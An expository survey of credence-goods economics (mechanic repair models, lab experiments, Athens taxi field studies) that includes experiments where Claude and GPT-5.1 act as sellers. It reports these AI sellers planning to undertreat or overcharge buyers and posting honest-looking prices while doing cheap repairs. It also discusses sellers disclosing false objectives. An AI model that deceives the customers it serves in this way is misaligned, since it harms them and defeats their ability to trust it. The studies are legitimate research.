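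A mechanic can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is doing the cheap repair on a car with a serious problem, which wastes the 2 points the repair cost and leaves the driver without a working car. Overtreatment is doing the expensive repair on a car with a small problem, which wastes 4 points. Overcharging is doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. This only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, but drivers who expect it may put off repairs they need.

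Dulleck and Kerschbamer make four assumptions that limit what the two sides can do.

| Assumption | Meaning | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identical buyers | All drivers face the same odds and value a working car equally | Different deals for different drivers |
| Commitment | A driver who accepts a diagnosis also accepts the repair from the same mechanic | Second opinions |
| Liability | The mechanic cannot leave a serious problem unsolved | Undertreatment |
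| Verifiability | The driver can prove which repair the mechanic did | Overcharging |

They also assume that everyone cares only about money, except that a mechanic who earns the same from either repair does the right one. Their main result is that if buyers are identical and committed, either liability or verifiability is enough for every car to get the right repair, even though neither lets the driver find out what the car needed.

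Every earlier model had included one of these two conditions, often implicitly, and the choice determined which type of fraud the model covered. A mechanic who can bill for a new engine without fitting one has no reason to fit one needlessly, so overtreatment is tempting only when overcharging is impossible.

### When neither condition holds

Without liability or verifiability, a selfish mechanic does the cheap repair on every car and bills for the expensive one. Drivers expect this. Half of them will get a working car, so a visit is worth 5 points on average before they pay. They get 1.6 points by staying at home, so they will pay at most 3.4, and the highest whole-number price they accept is 3. At that price the mechanic earns 1 point, which is less than the 1.6 available without trading. No repairs take place, although giving each car the repair it needs would have left the two sides 2.8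 points better off on average.

No other price would help. Cheap repairs for everyone create only 3 points, less than the 3.2 the two sides already have. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare the result to Akerlof's lemons, with a hidden action in place of a hidden type. The mechanics are all identical, and each of them would be better off if they could credibly promise an honest repair.

As in Akerlof's market, whether trade collapses completely depends on the values involved. If a working car were worth 12 points, drivers would pay up to 4 points for a 50% chance of getting one, and mechanics would earn 2 points per car. Trade would continue, but mechanics would leave every serious problem unsolved.

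### One price under liability

Liability can come from a warranty, or from a rule that the driver pays only if the car runs. The driver is now sure of a working car and will pay up to 8 points for it. The mechanic can still bill for the expensive repair whatever the car needed, and always does. So the lower listed price has no effect, and the garage in practice charges 8 for everything.

The mechanic keeps the difference between the price and the cost of the repair, and so chooses the cheapest repair that works, which is also the right one. The mechanic earns 6 points on a small problem and 2 on a serious one, or 4 on average. Drivers with small problems may be billed for work that the mechanic did not do. They are no worse off than they expected, since they came in prepared to pay 8 points, and in effect they insure the drivers with serious problems.

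Dulleck and Kerschbamer see this pattern in the fixed taxi fares to many airports and in American health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a fixed fee. They add that patients often accuse these organisations of giving cheap treatment to people who need expensive treatment. A fixed fee tempts providers to undertreat whenever liability is weak, as it often is in medicine, because some illnesses have no cure and nobody can prove to a court that a pain has gone.

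### Equal markups under verifiability

Now suppose drivers can prove which repair the mechanic did, for instance by asking for the old engine, but have no remedy if the car still does not run. The bill must match the work, so the mechanic does whichever repair has the larger markup (price minus cost). In the next table, the price of the cheap repair stays at 6 while the price of the expensive one rises.

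| Price of expensive repair | Markup on cheap repair | Markup on expensive repair | What the mechanic does | Driver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | Always the cheap repair | −1 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | Always the cheap repair | −1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | The right repair | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 5 | Always the expensive repair | −1 |

Drivers gain 3 points on average when the price of the expensive repair rises from 9 to 10. At 9, the mechanic never does that repair, and half the drivers pay 6 points for a car that still does not run. At 10, the mechanic has no reason to prefer either repair and does the one the car needs.

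A selfish mechanic will choose the prices 6 and 10 because drivers can work all this out in advance. If the cheap repair is more profitable for the mechanic, drivers will pay no more than 3 for it, which leaves the mechanic 1 point. If the expensive repair is more profitable, they will pay no more than 8 for it, which leaves 2 points. With equal markups they will pay up to 6 and 10, which leaves 4 points. A mechanic without competitors keeps most of the value that a visit creates, and so gains from prices that make honest work believable.

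Dulleck and Kerschbamer find signs of equal markups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate, and in travel agents who earn about the same on every booking. But a garage with spare time must earn as much on a fuse as on an engine, and they expect that most customers would punish such a price for a fuse with malicious gossip. A fully booked garage avoids this problem because it compares profit per hour instead of profit per job, and an engine takes longer to fit, so it can carry a larger markup. Half seriously, they advise readers to choose an expert with a long queue.

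### Prices of 6 and 8

Charging 6 points for a small repair and 8 for a big one looks fairer than charging 6 and 10. At 6 and 8, if the mechanic is honest, the driver and the mechanic each gain 4 points from a small repair and 2 from a big one. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) offers this even split as a reason these prices were popular when people played the game. At 6 and 10, a driver with a serious problem pays 10 points for a working car worth 10, and so gains nothing.

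The fair-looking price list gives the mechanic an incentive to undertreat, because a cheap repair earns him 4 points and an expensive one only 2. The table shows what a selfish mechanic would do at these prices under each combination of conditions.

| Conditions | What the mechanic does | Driver's average gain | Mechanic's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cheap repair for all, bill of 8 | −3 | 6 |
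| Verifiability only | Cheap repair for all, bill of 6 | −1 | 4 |
| Liability only | Right repair, bill of 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | Right repair, honest bill | 3 | 3 |

Since staying at home is worth 1.6 points, drivers who reason this way would turn down the list in the first two rows and accept it in the last two.

When both conditions hold, the markup on the expensive repair can be equal to or smaller than the markup on the cheap one, because liability already rules out undertreatment. The seller can choose prices of 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8. A taxi ride comes close to this case. The meter shows how far the taxi went, and the passenger pays only on arrival, so the driver's remaining temptation is to take a needlessly long route. The fixed charge at the start of each ride weakens that temptation, because it makes several short trips more profitable than one long one.

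### Competition without protection

So far, each driver has been paired with one mechanic at random. Suppose instead that four mechanics post their prices, four drivers choose among them, and each mechanic can serve any number of cars. If liability or verifiability holds, every car still gets the right repair, and competition only shifts gains from mechanics to drivers. Under liability, the price falls from 8 to 5 or 6. Under verifiability, the two repair prices fall from 6 and 10 to either 3 and 7 or 4 and 8. At the lower option in each case, a driver's average gain rises from 2 points to 5.

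If neither condition holds, mechanics still give everyone the cheap repair, so drivers still refuse to pay more than 3. But a mechanic who earns only 1 point per car can now serve several cars. If three mechanics post a price of 3, each earns about 1.65 points on average, slightly more than the 1.6 from staying out, but if all four do, each earns only about 1.51. In the stable outcome, each mechanic therefore posts 3 with a probability of 84% and otherwise asks for more than any driver would pay. All four ask too much only about six times in 10,000, so nearly every driver finds a mechanic.

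Trade takes place in almost every round, but half the cars leave still broken. Drivers get 2 points on average instead of the 1.6 they would get without trading, and mechanics gain nothing. The total gain is 0.4 points per driver-mechanic pair out of a possible 2.8, which is one seventh, or slightly less once the rare rounds without trade are counted. Competition has restored trade but little of its potential value, so the number of sales is a poor measure of how well such a market works.

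Letting drivers recognise mechanics they have used before does not change the prediction if the pairing is still random. Dulleck and colleagues' game has 16 rounds, and all the players know this. A selfish mechanic cheats in the last round, when there is no future business to protect. Drivers expect this and stay away in that round whatever happened earlier, so good work in round 15 earns no reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When drivers can also choose their mechanic, they can reward good work at no cost by coming back. This makes additional outcomes possible, in which some mechanics charge 5 and do honest work for the first nine rounds.

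### Buyers who differ

If drivers differ and one mechanic dominates the market, the mechanic may treat some of them honestly and others not. Suppose repairs are verifiable, half the drivers are careful owners with a 25% chance of a serious problem, and the other half are careless owners with a 75% chance. Both kinds will pay up to 8 points on average for a sure repair. The highest equal-markup prices that both will accept are 5 for a minor repair and 9 for a serious one, which earn the mechanic 3 points per car.

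The mechanic can earn more by making two offers. One is an honest diagnosis, with a price of 7 for the cheap repair and 11 for the expensive one, which costs a careful owner 8 on average. The other is the expensive repair for 8, with no real diagnosis. Careless owners take it, since the honest offer would cost them 10 on average. The mechanic now earns 5 on each careful owner and 2 on each careless one, or 3.5 on average. A quarter of the careless owners get a new engine they did not need.

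Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in computer shops, where some customers get advice from a specialist dealer and others buy whatever a warehouse offers. If buyers differ instead in how much they value a working car, undertreatment replaces overtreatment. Competition removes both distortions by pushing prices down to cost.

### Second opinions

A single price for all repairs works only if drivers cannot easily go elsewhere after a diagnosis. Suppose that liability holds without verifiability, that competition has pushed the single price down to the average cost of 4, and that each diagnosis costs the driver 1 point in time and fees. A visit then costs the driver 5. A rival who offers only the cheap repair, at 2.90, can attract every driver's first visit. Drivers with small problems save money, while those with serious problems go on to a mechanic who charges 4 and pay for a second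 diagnosis. The average cost to a driver is 4.95, which is less than 5.

The other mechanics now see only serious cases, which cost them 6 points each, so they have to raise their price to 6. Competition among the new specialists lowers the price of the cheap repair to 2. Every car still gets the right repair, but half the drivers pay for two diagnoses, and the average cost rises from 5 points to 5.50. No mechanic can restore the old arrangement alone, because a single price of 4 would attract only the serious cases. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give backyard garages and certified dealers as an example of this specialisation. Mechanics would not specialise this way if a diagnosis cost more than 2 points, or if repairs were verifiable, since each repair could then have a price close to its own cost.

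Second opinions can also lead to overcharging if a rule keeps the price of the expensive repair close to its cost. Suppose the expensive repair sells for 6, the cheap one sells for 4, and each visit costs the driver a third of a point. In the stable outcome, mechanics tell a third of the drivers with small problems that they need the expensive repair. Drivers who hear this on a first visit accept 40% of the time. Otherwise, they visit one other mechanic and accept what that mechanic says.

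Neither side can gain by changing its behavior. A lie raises the mechanic's profit from 2 points to 4, but only half the drivers who hear it accept, so lying earns no more on average than honesty. A second opinion costs the driver a third of a point and has a one-in-six chance of saving 2 points, so the expected saving equals the cost. Fraud stays moderate because drivers sometimes check. If mechanics can set any price, this outcome disappears, because a specialist in cheap repairs can undercut the others.

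A right to refuse does not protect buyers much if the seller sets the prices. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, Hu and Lei (2023) study a single expert whose client can turn down the advice. With a fixed probability, a monitor forces the expert to report the test result truthfully, but the client cannot tell when this happens. If the probability is high enough, the expert runs a fully informative test and sets prices that leave the client with none of the benefit. More monitoring then raises the expert's profit without making the client better off. Hu and Lei also find that a lower price imposed from outside can harm the client by discouraging the expert from giving information, much as the driver was worse off with a price of 9 than with 10.

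### What the model leaves out

Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that buyers know the seller's costs, which they call a very strong assumption. Without it, a driver cannot infer the mechanic's incentives from the price list. Prices of 6 and 10 look honest to someone who thinks that an engine costs the garage 6 points. If it costs 5, the mechanic earns more from engines and fits one in every car. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 extension of the model by Hilger in which buyers cannot observe costs and sellers mistreat them under many kinds of pricing.

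The model also assumes that no sellers care about their customers. If slightly more than half of the mechanics did, the market could stay open even when neither condition holds. Suppose every repair is priced at 6 points and a share g of mechanics always do the right repair. A driver's average gain is then 5 + 5g − 6, which exceeds 1.6 when g is more than 52%. An honest mechanic earns 2 points per car at this price, enough to stay in business, although a dishonest one earns 4.

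Kerschbamer and colleagues point out that the predicted market collapse would still occur if some sellers were spiteful, but not necessarily if some were kind. Equal markups, by contrast, work with kind sellers but fail with spiteful ones, because a mechanic who earns the same from either repair loses nothing by leaving a car broken. An envious mechanic may also overtreat. At prices of 3 and 7, the mechanic earns 1 point from either repair, while a driver with a small problem gains 7 from the right repair and 3 from a needless new engine. A mechanic who resents the driver's larger gain can reduce it by replacing the engine, without earning any less. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers in the researchers' experiments behaved as the standard theory assumes.

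If sellers differ in honesty, a fair price list is weaker evidence of honest work. *The Good, the Bad and the Naive* (Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) proposes a model in which good sellers post fair prices and treat customers well, while bad ones copy those prices and cheat on quality.

Diagnosis in the model takes the seller no effort and is never wrong. Liu and colleagues instead suppose that some experts always find the true problem and others are right only with probability q. In the example with even odds, an expert who follows such a diagnosis creates 1 + 5q points of value per car, while one who always does the expensive repair creates 4, so following the diagnosis is better only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If customers can see how able each expert is, prices still lead to the best outcome, and a weak expert sells everyone the expensive repair.

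Problems arise when customers cannot see how able an expert is. Suppose that repairs are verifiable, half the experts always diagnose correctly, and the other half do so 55% of the time. In the best arrangement, the able experts follow their diagnoses and the weak ones ignore theirs, which creates 5 points per car. But the market can also settle into an arrangement where every expert always does the expensive repair, which creates only 4 points because the able experts' skill is wasted. Raising the weak experts' accuracy from 55% to 59% would then make no difference. Competition would not help either, because it shifts the gains to customers without changing the repairs.

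The possible outcomes depend partly on whether experts know how good they are. When experts earn the same from both repairs, the best arrangement is always available if they do what is best for the customer, but it may not be if they follow their own diagnoses. Equal markups remove the reason to lie but do not correct honest mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts follow their own diagnoses when they are overconfident or unaware of their limits, as an AI developer may be about its model's dispositions.

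A fine for insufficient repairs works better, provided someone can prove that a repair failed. Liu and colleagues find that even a small fine rules out the outcomes in which every expert sells the same repair to everybody. A large fine can lead some weak experts to sell the expensive repair too often, because it is their only sure way to avoid paying the fine. Insurance is a further complication, because insured patients have less reason to object to treatment they do not need. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2020) combines insurance and uncertain diagnosis in a single model.

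## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models

Researchers can test the mechanic model's predictions by paying people to play the game. Dulleck and colleagues did this with 936 students, using the costs and prices given above. Each group had four buyers and four sellers and played 16 rounds. Everyone knew the costs, the odds and the number of rounds. Participants earned 14 euros on average.

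The researchers switched four features on or off: liability, verifiability, buyers' ability to recognise sellers they had met before, and buyers' freedom to choose among the four sellers. This gave 16 conditions, and each student took part in only one. In the four baseline conditions, shown in the next table, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random and buyers could not recognise sellers. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the players realised.

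| Protection | Predicted trade | Actual trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment of serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 100% | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 100% | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 100% | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability worked nearly as well as the theory predicts, while verifiability made no significant difference. The market with no protection did not collapse, partly because some sellers were honest at their own expense. There, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, and about three in ten always did the cheap repair. With verifiability alone, 16% were always honest and about four in ten always did the cheap repair.

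Buyers in markets without liability earned about 1 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading. They were less likely to trade again after a failed repair (32%) than after a successful one (57%). But they learned slowly, in part because a buyer with a small problem could not discover that the seller was a cheat. Buyers of an AI model are in this position most of the time if the conditions that would expose a bad disposition seldom arise.

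Liability kept sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, but it did not stop them from overcharging. They charged for an expensive repair they had not done in 75% of the cases where they had the chance. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment with liability but no verifiability. The seller announced a diagnosis and a price, and the buyer could refuse. About 60% of sellers who saw a mild problem called it severe, and only 5.45% of sellers never lied. Buyers accepted about 80% of the high-priced offers and still gained on average.

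### Reputation and competition

The next table gives trade and then efficiency for all 16 conditions.

| Protection | Random pairs | Recognisable sellers | Choice of seller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% / 18% | 63% / 27% | 73% / 13% | 85% / 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% / 16% | 60% / 30% | 88% / 34% | 93% / 46% |
| Liability | 82% / 84% | 76% / 72% | 99% / 92% | 98% / 96% |
| Both | 82% / 81% | 76% / 71% | 98% / 88% | 99% / 93% |

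Letting buyers recognise sellers did not change efficiency significantly in any of the four protection conditions. With no protection, buyers became more trusting and trade rose from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation, but in their markets buyers always noticed when they were cheated. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation is worth less when cheating can go undetected. Buyers in their experiment knew only their own history with a seller, so it did not test whether shared reviews would work better.

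Competition cut prices by about 2 points and raised trade under every kind of protection. With no protection, the extra trade did not raise efficiency, because sellers left 73% of serious problems unsolved. When repairs were verifiable, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, still far below the 92% reached with liability. Under liability, sellers undercut one another so much that they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

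### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability works only when sellers earn the same markup on both repairs, and the students posted such prices only about 4% of the time. About 95% of their price lists made the cheap repair more profitable. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, which looks fair but gives sellers an incentive to undertreat.

Dulleck and colleagues warn that this is not the whole explanation. Even sellers with equal markups gave about 40% of buyers with small problems an expensive repair they did not need. Envy would explain this, because at prices of 4 and 8, the most common equal-markup list, a needless repair cuts the buyer's gain to 2 points, the same as the seller earns. The evidence is thin, because only 4% of the price lists in that condition, fewer than 30, had equal markups.

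The same mix of kind and envious sellers can therefore produce better outcomes than the theory predicts in a market with no protection, and worse outcomes than it predicts under verifiability. Under liability, envious sellers cannot act on their envy, because a needless repair costs the seller money and leaves the buyer's bill unchanged.

All these sellers had a free and perfect diagnosis, but AI developers have no such diagnosis of their models' dispositions. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, gave some sellers a diagnosis that was right only 70% of the time. Among the 576 participants, sellers with the less accurate diagnosis provided the right service less often, and buyers were less willing to trade with them. Honest mistakes by sellers can therefore reduce trade too.

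### Replacing people with Claude

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the same game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) in some or all of the roles. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round, and a seller without customers earned nothing. The table shows how many buyers visited a seller in the four kinds of market. Ranges cover different versions of the experiment.

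| Buyer | Seller | Visits with no protection | Visits with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 0% | 100% |
| Person | Person | 66% | 78% |
| Person | Claude | 44–50% | 77–78% |
| Person | Person who may delegate to Claude | 56–80% | 76–87% |

When Claude played both sides, no buyer visited any seller in the 320 markets without liability, half of which had verifiability. The sellers set their prices too high, and the buyers assumed that every seller would cheat if it could. That assumption was usually right, since sellers cheated consistently when they had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff.

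Erlei also told some sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and others to "maximize the total payoff" of both. With no protection in place, either instruction made Claude mostly honest. But there were no sales, because buyers could not see the instruction and treated honest sellers like the rest, much as in Akerlof's market.

Human buyers were less suspicious of human sellers than Claude buyers were of Claude sellers, and they had less reason to be, since about 70% of the human sellers planned to treat every buyer honestly. Erlei measures efficiency as total income divided by the highest possible income, so a market with no trade scores 27%. With no protection, the human market scored 61%, while markets with human buyers and Claude as a selfish seller scored 37% to 38%. With liability, both reached about 84%, though Claude usually kept a larger share of the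 gains.

One group of Claude sellers received data from 300 choices in the human market. With verifiability, they posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave both repairs the same markup, and attracted 67% of buyers. They then did the cheap repair on every car. Because the markups were equal, sellers told to care only about their own payoff had no reason either to cheat or to be honest. Buyers who took the prices as a promise of honest work lost money.

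### Letting sellers choose and disclose an objective

In the last kind of market, human sellers could let Claude set prices and choose repairs for them, and a large majority did. Some sellers could only use a Claude that maximised their own payoff, while others could pick its objective from a list of four. The two most popular choices were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff of both sides, and about 20% chose fairness. Erlei either showed buyers the objective or hid it. The table shows average points per person in the markets with no protection.

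| Claude's objective | Shown to buyers? | Efficiency | Buyer's income | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by seller | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by seller | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Among sellers who could choose, disclosing Claude's objective cut the share of buyers going to those with a selfish Claude from 53% to 11%, and raised the share going to those with a Claude that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%. Disclosure raised efficiency by more than 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 for liability, but made no significant difference when liability was already in place. Sellers as a group earned most, 1.9 points, when every Claude was selfish and no buyer knew it, which suggests that few would disclose the objective voluntarily.

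### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instead of Claude for both buyers and sellers. In 600 single-round markets, liability again brought every buyer into the market. With no protection, buyers visited only the sellers told to maximise the total payoff, whose low prices attracted them but left no profit. With verifiability, selfish sellers charged 5 and 9, with equal markups, and got no customers, while sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, got every customer, and planned to undertreat them. The buyers seemed to respond to low prices and ignore what the markups implied about the sellers' incentives.

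Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market. In the unprotected market with selfish sellers, nearly every buyer traded from the fourth round on, although the sellers nearly always planned to undertreat them. The next table compares efficiency in these longer games with the human results from 2011. Buyers could choose among sellers in every case.

| Sellers | No protection | No protection, recognisable sellers | Verifiability | Verifiability, recognisable sellers |
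|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 13% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 87% | 85% | 95% | 84% |

Neither verifiability nor reputation consistently raised efficiency. Letting buyers recognise sellers raised it from 47% to 78% when the sellers had no stated objective, but cut it from 50% to 19% when they were selfish. Verifiability usually lowered efficiency for both groups. Instructions to care about the buyer had a much larger effect, keeping efficiency at 75% or above under every rule. But sellers who maximised the total payoff lost about a point per round in the unprotected markets, a loss no firm could sustain.

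The GPT-5.1 markets look better than the human ones partly because the 2011 design had human sellers give up 1.6 points by trading, while GPT-5.1 sellers gave up nothing. If every buyer trades and every car gets the cheap repair, the GPT-5.1 market scores 32%, but the 2011 market scores less than one seventh. Comparisons among the GPT-5.1 rows are more reliable than comparisons with the human row.

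### An instruction is not a disposition

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 with much more capable models, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would trade. The zero visits in the Claude market, for example, may reflect caution specific to that model, since GPT-5.1 buyers were already less cautious.

A more lasting limitation is that both studies changed the sellers' behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt. A model's response to such a sentence is only one part of the disposition it brings to the prompt. The response also depended on the rules of the market. Claude sellers told to care about fairness were honest when buyers had no protection, but with verifiability they undertreated half of the buyers with serious problems. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff were honest in both of those markets, but overcharged 92% of the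 time under liability, where overcharging moved money from buyers to sellers without changing the total. That is consistent with the instruction, but a buyer who had read it might not have expected to be overcharged.

Instructions also become less effective as conditions get harder. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one fraudster ran several of the 12 seller accounts. The buyers were newer models, namely Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. An instruction to examine listings sceptically cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% when Gemini was the buyer and half the accounts were fraudulent. In a second market, where sellers tended to undercut one another into bankruptcy, an instruction to keep prices above cost stopped working once each customer compared five sellers. Karten and colleagues then trained a much smaller model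 on both markets with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and it did better overall than all the larger models they tested. The trained behaviour held up better than the prompted behaviour, although they tested it in the same kinds of market they had used for training.

### When buyers could believe a disclosed objective

A seller who lets an AI make the decisions can publish the written objective it is told to follow, while a mechanic cannot show a customer his motives. This kind of disclosure is specific to AI, and it might reduce the credence problem without anyone having to judge the repair.

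The published text helps only if it is a credible commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe it will be kept. In Erlei's experiment, the sellers had no chance to lie because the researcher passed on the true objective, and no reason to lie because they did not know that buyers might see it. In a real market, a selfish seller could publish a caring objective and run a selfish one. Buyers would expect this and ignore the disclosure, as Erlei acknowledges.

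Buyers can believe a disclosure only if the seller expects to lose more from lying than it gains. As with hidden safety work, the expected loss is the chance of exposure times the loss that would follow. Suppose a seller in the repair game charges 8 points for every repair and claims to maximise the total payoff, but secretly tells its AI to do only cheap repairs. It saves 4 points on each serious problem, or 2 points per customer on average. If an inspector checks one job in ten and always spots the switch, lying is unprofitable only if the seller stands to lose more than 20 points per customer, two and a half times the price of a repair.

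Sellers can put up such a stake themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the ways to make agents' commitments binding. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a form of escrow in an online market where GPT-4o played buyers and sellers. When only ratings restrained them, sellers advertised poor goods as good ones. They did so less when they could attach a deposit to a claim, which a buyer could win by showing that the claim was false. These buyers learned the true quality after each purchase, so they knew when to challenge. Buyers of a credence good don't learn it, so they would rarely claim a deposit on the quality of the work. A deposit on the AI's published objective could work better, because an inspector can compare it with the instructions that the AI actually received.

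The inspector would need the complete instructions for the customer's own job, since a seller could publish one text and add a second that overrides it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a similar idea in game theory, in which players commit to computer programs and read each other's code before they play. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes run into difficulty when players cannot inspect the code fully or can change it after inspection. Buyers cannot fully inspect a language model even if the seller hides nothing, because its behaviour also depends on its weights, and nobody can yet reliably read a disposition from them. A provider could prove which objective it gave its model, but buyers would still need evidence from tests that the model follows it, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in AISI's replays even when told not to.

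## Field experiments on taxi drivers, mechanics, repair shops and doctors

The sellers in the laboratory were students or language models, and the students knew they were in an experiment. To learn how working drivers, mechanics and dentists treat customers, economists send them trained buyers who pose as customers. Every buyer presents the same problem, and the researchers already know what would solve it. If two garages inspect the same car and only one recommends a repair, the difference must come from the garages.

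Records of real customers are harder to interpret than visits by undercover buyers. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), a survey of credence goods experiments, cites American research in which the share of caesarean births rose and fell with the extra fee that doctors earned for them, although the fee was unrelated to medical need. In Japan, where doctors may sell the drugs they prescribe, they tended to prescribe drugs with higher markups. These studies cover many real patients, but patients differ in ways that records miss. With undercover buyers, a researcher can change one sentence in the script and keep everything else the same.

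The share of sellers who provide the wrong service includes both fraud and honest mistakes. A difference in service between undercover customers who follow different scripts is better evidence of fraud, because a driver who gets lost by accident will do so whatever language the passenger speaks.

### Passengers who seem lost

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) chose taxi rides in Athens for *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* because they leave little room for honest error. The passenger names an address, so the driver can hardly misjudge where they need to go. An unnecessary detour is overtreatment and is unlikely to benefit the passenger. The Greek government sets fares nationwide, so anyone who knows the route can work out the correct price, and any excess is overcharging.

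In Athens in July 2010, a daytime taxi ride cost €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre, or about 18 cents a minute when the taxi was moving at less than 16 km/h. A driver earned an estimated 37 cents a minute after fuel on a detour, compared with 16 cents in a traffic jam. The fixed charge rewarded drivers for picking up more passengers, but it did little to discourage detours because Athens had so many taxis that drivers often queued for a long time between rides. It had about 350 taxis per 100,000 people, while London had 280 and Berlin 210. Drivers who leased a taxi paid a fixed sum of about €35 per shift and kept all the fares, including anything they gained by cheating.

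Three experimenters took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart, so that traffic affected them equally. One gave only the destination, in Greek. The second asked in Greek whether the driver knew the address and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same thing in English. A driver could take either of the last two on a detour with little risk. Fares are the same all over Greece, so only the English speaker seemed unlikely to know them. The experimenters swapped roles between routes, and each carried a GPS logger that recorded the taxi's path.

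The full experiment covered 348 rides on 16 routes averaging about 13 km. Drivers took the two kinds of passenger who admitted not knowing the city on detours about twice as long as those for the passenger who seemed local. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners and 6% of the Greek speakers. An overcharge added about €3, or roughly 25%, to the price of a ride, while detours added less than €1 on average. Overcharging therefore cost the average foreigner about 70 cents a ride and the average Greek speaker less than 20 cents.

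The drivers had almost no reason to worry about their reputation. With 14,000 taxis in the city, a passenger was unlikely to meet the same driver again. Even so, 77% of drivers charged foreigners the correct fare for the distance driven.

Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that the design cannot show whether drivers cheated foreigners because the passengers seemed ignorant of the fares or because they were foreign. The study also measures detours against the shortest of the three rides, so it understates them when all three drivers took a long route.

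To vary their apparent income, the experimenters sometimes wore a suit, carried a briefcase and asked for an expensive hotel, and sometimes wore casual clothes, carried a backpack and asked for a cheap hostel. In the first 174 rides, passengers who looked rich had longer detours and paid slightly more in false charges. After the number of rides doubled, *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) reported no strong evidence of an effect of income. The effect of language was more stable, with an overcharging rate for English speakers of 19% in the first 174 rides and 23% in the full sample.

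### When someone else pays

An insured patient may ask for more treatment than she needs because the insurer pays for it. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, call this first-degree moral hazard. In second-degree moral hazard, a seller such as a doctor recommends more treatment, or charges more for the same treatment, because he expects the insured patient not to care about the bill. Both kinds raise spending, so they are hard to tell apart in insurance records. An experiment with undercover buyers rules out the first kind, because the buyers follow a script.

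The researchers returned to Athens taxis with two male and two female assistants. All four took the same route at almost the same time, told the driver they were not from Athens, and asked for a receipt. Two added that they needed it because their employer would reimburse them.

This sentence made drivers much more likely to overcharge but had no detectable effect on detours. In *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Balafoutas describes the final results and gives overcharging rates of 37% with reimbursement and 20% without. In 86 of the 112 cases of overcharging, the driver added a bogus surcharge for a trip to or from the airport, the port or a station. In 14 cases the driver manipulated the meter or used the night tariff during the day, and in 12 the driver rounded the fare up by more than 5%.

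According to a footnote in the published paper, some results from the first 256 rides were only marginally significant, and the researchers added 144 more rides on the advice of the journal's editor and referees. In a blog post, *Beware bogus taxi surcharges when travelling on an expense account* (2017), an economics lecturer objects that researchers who collect data until a result becomes significant will find effects that do not exist.

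The objection holds in general, but the added rides can be examined separately. Their rates in the table come from subtracting the first sample from the published totals.

| Rides | Overcharged, employer pays | Overcharged, no mention of employer |
|---|---|---|
| First 256 (2013) | 35% | 23% |
| Added 144 (2014) | about 39% | about 14% |
| All 400 | 37% | 20% |

The difference was larger in the added rides than in the first sample, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The added rides therefore replicated the original result.

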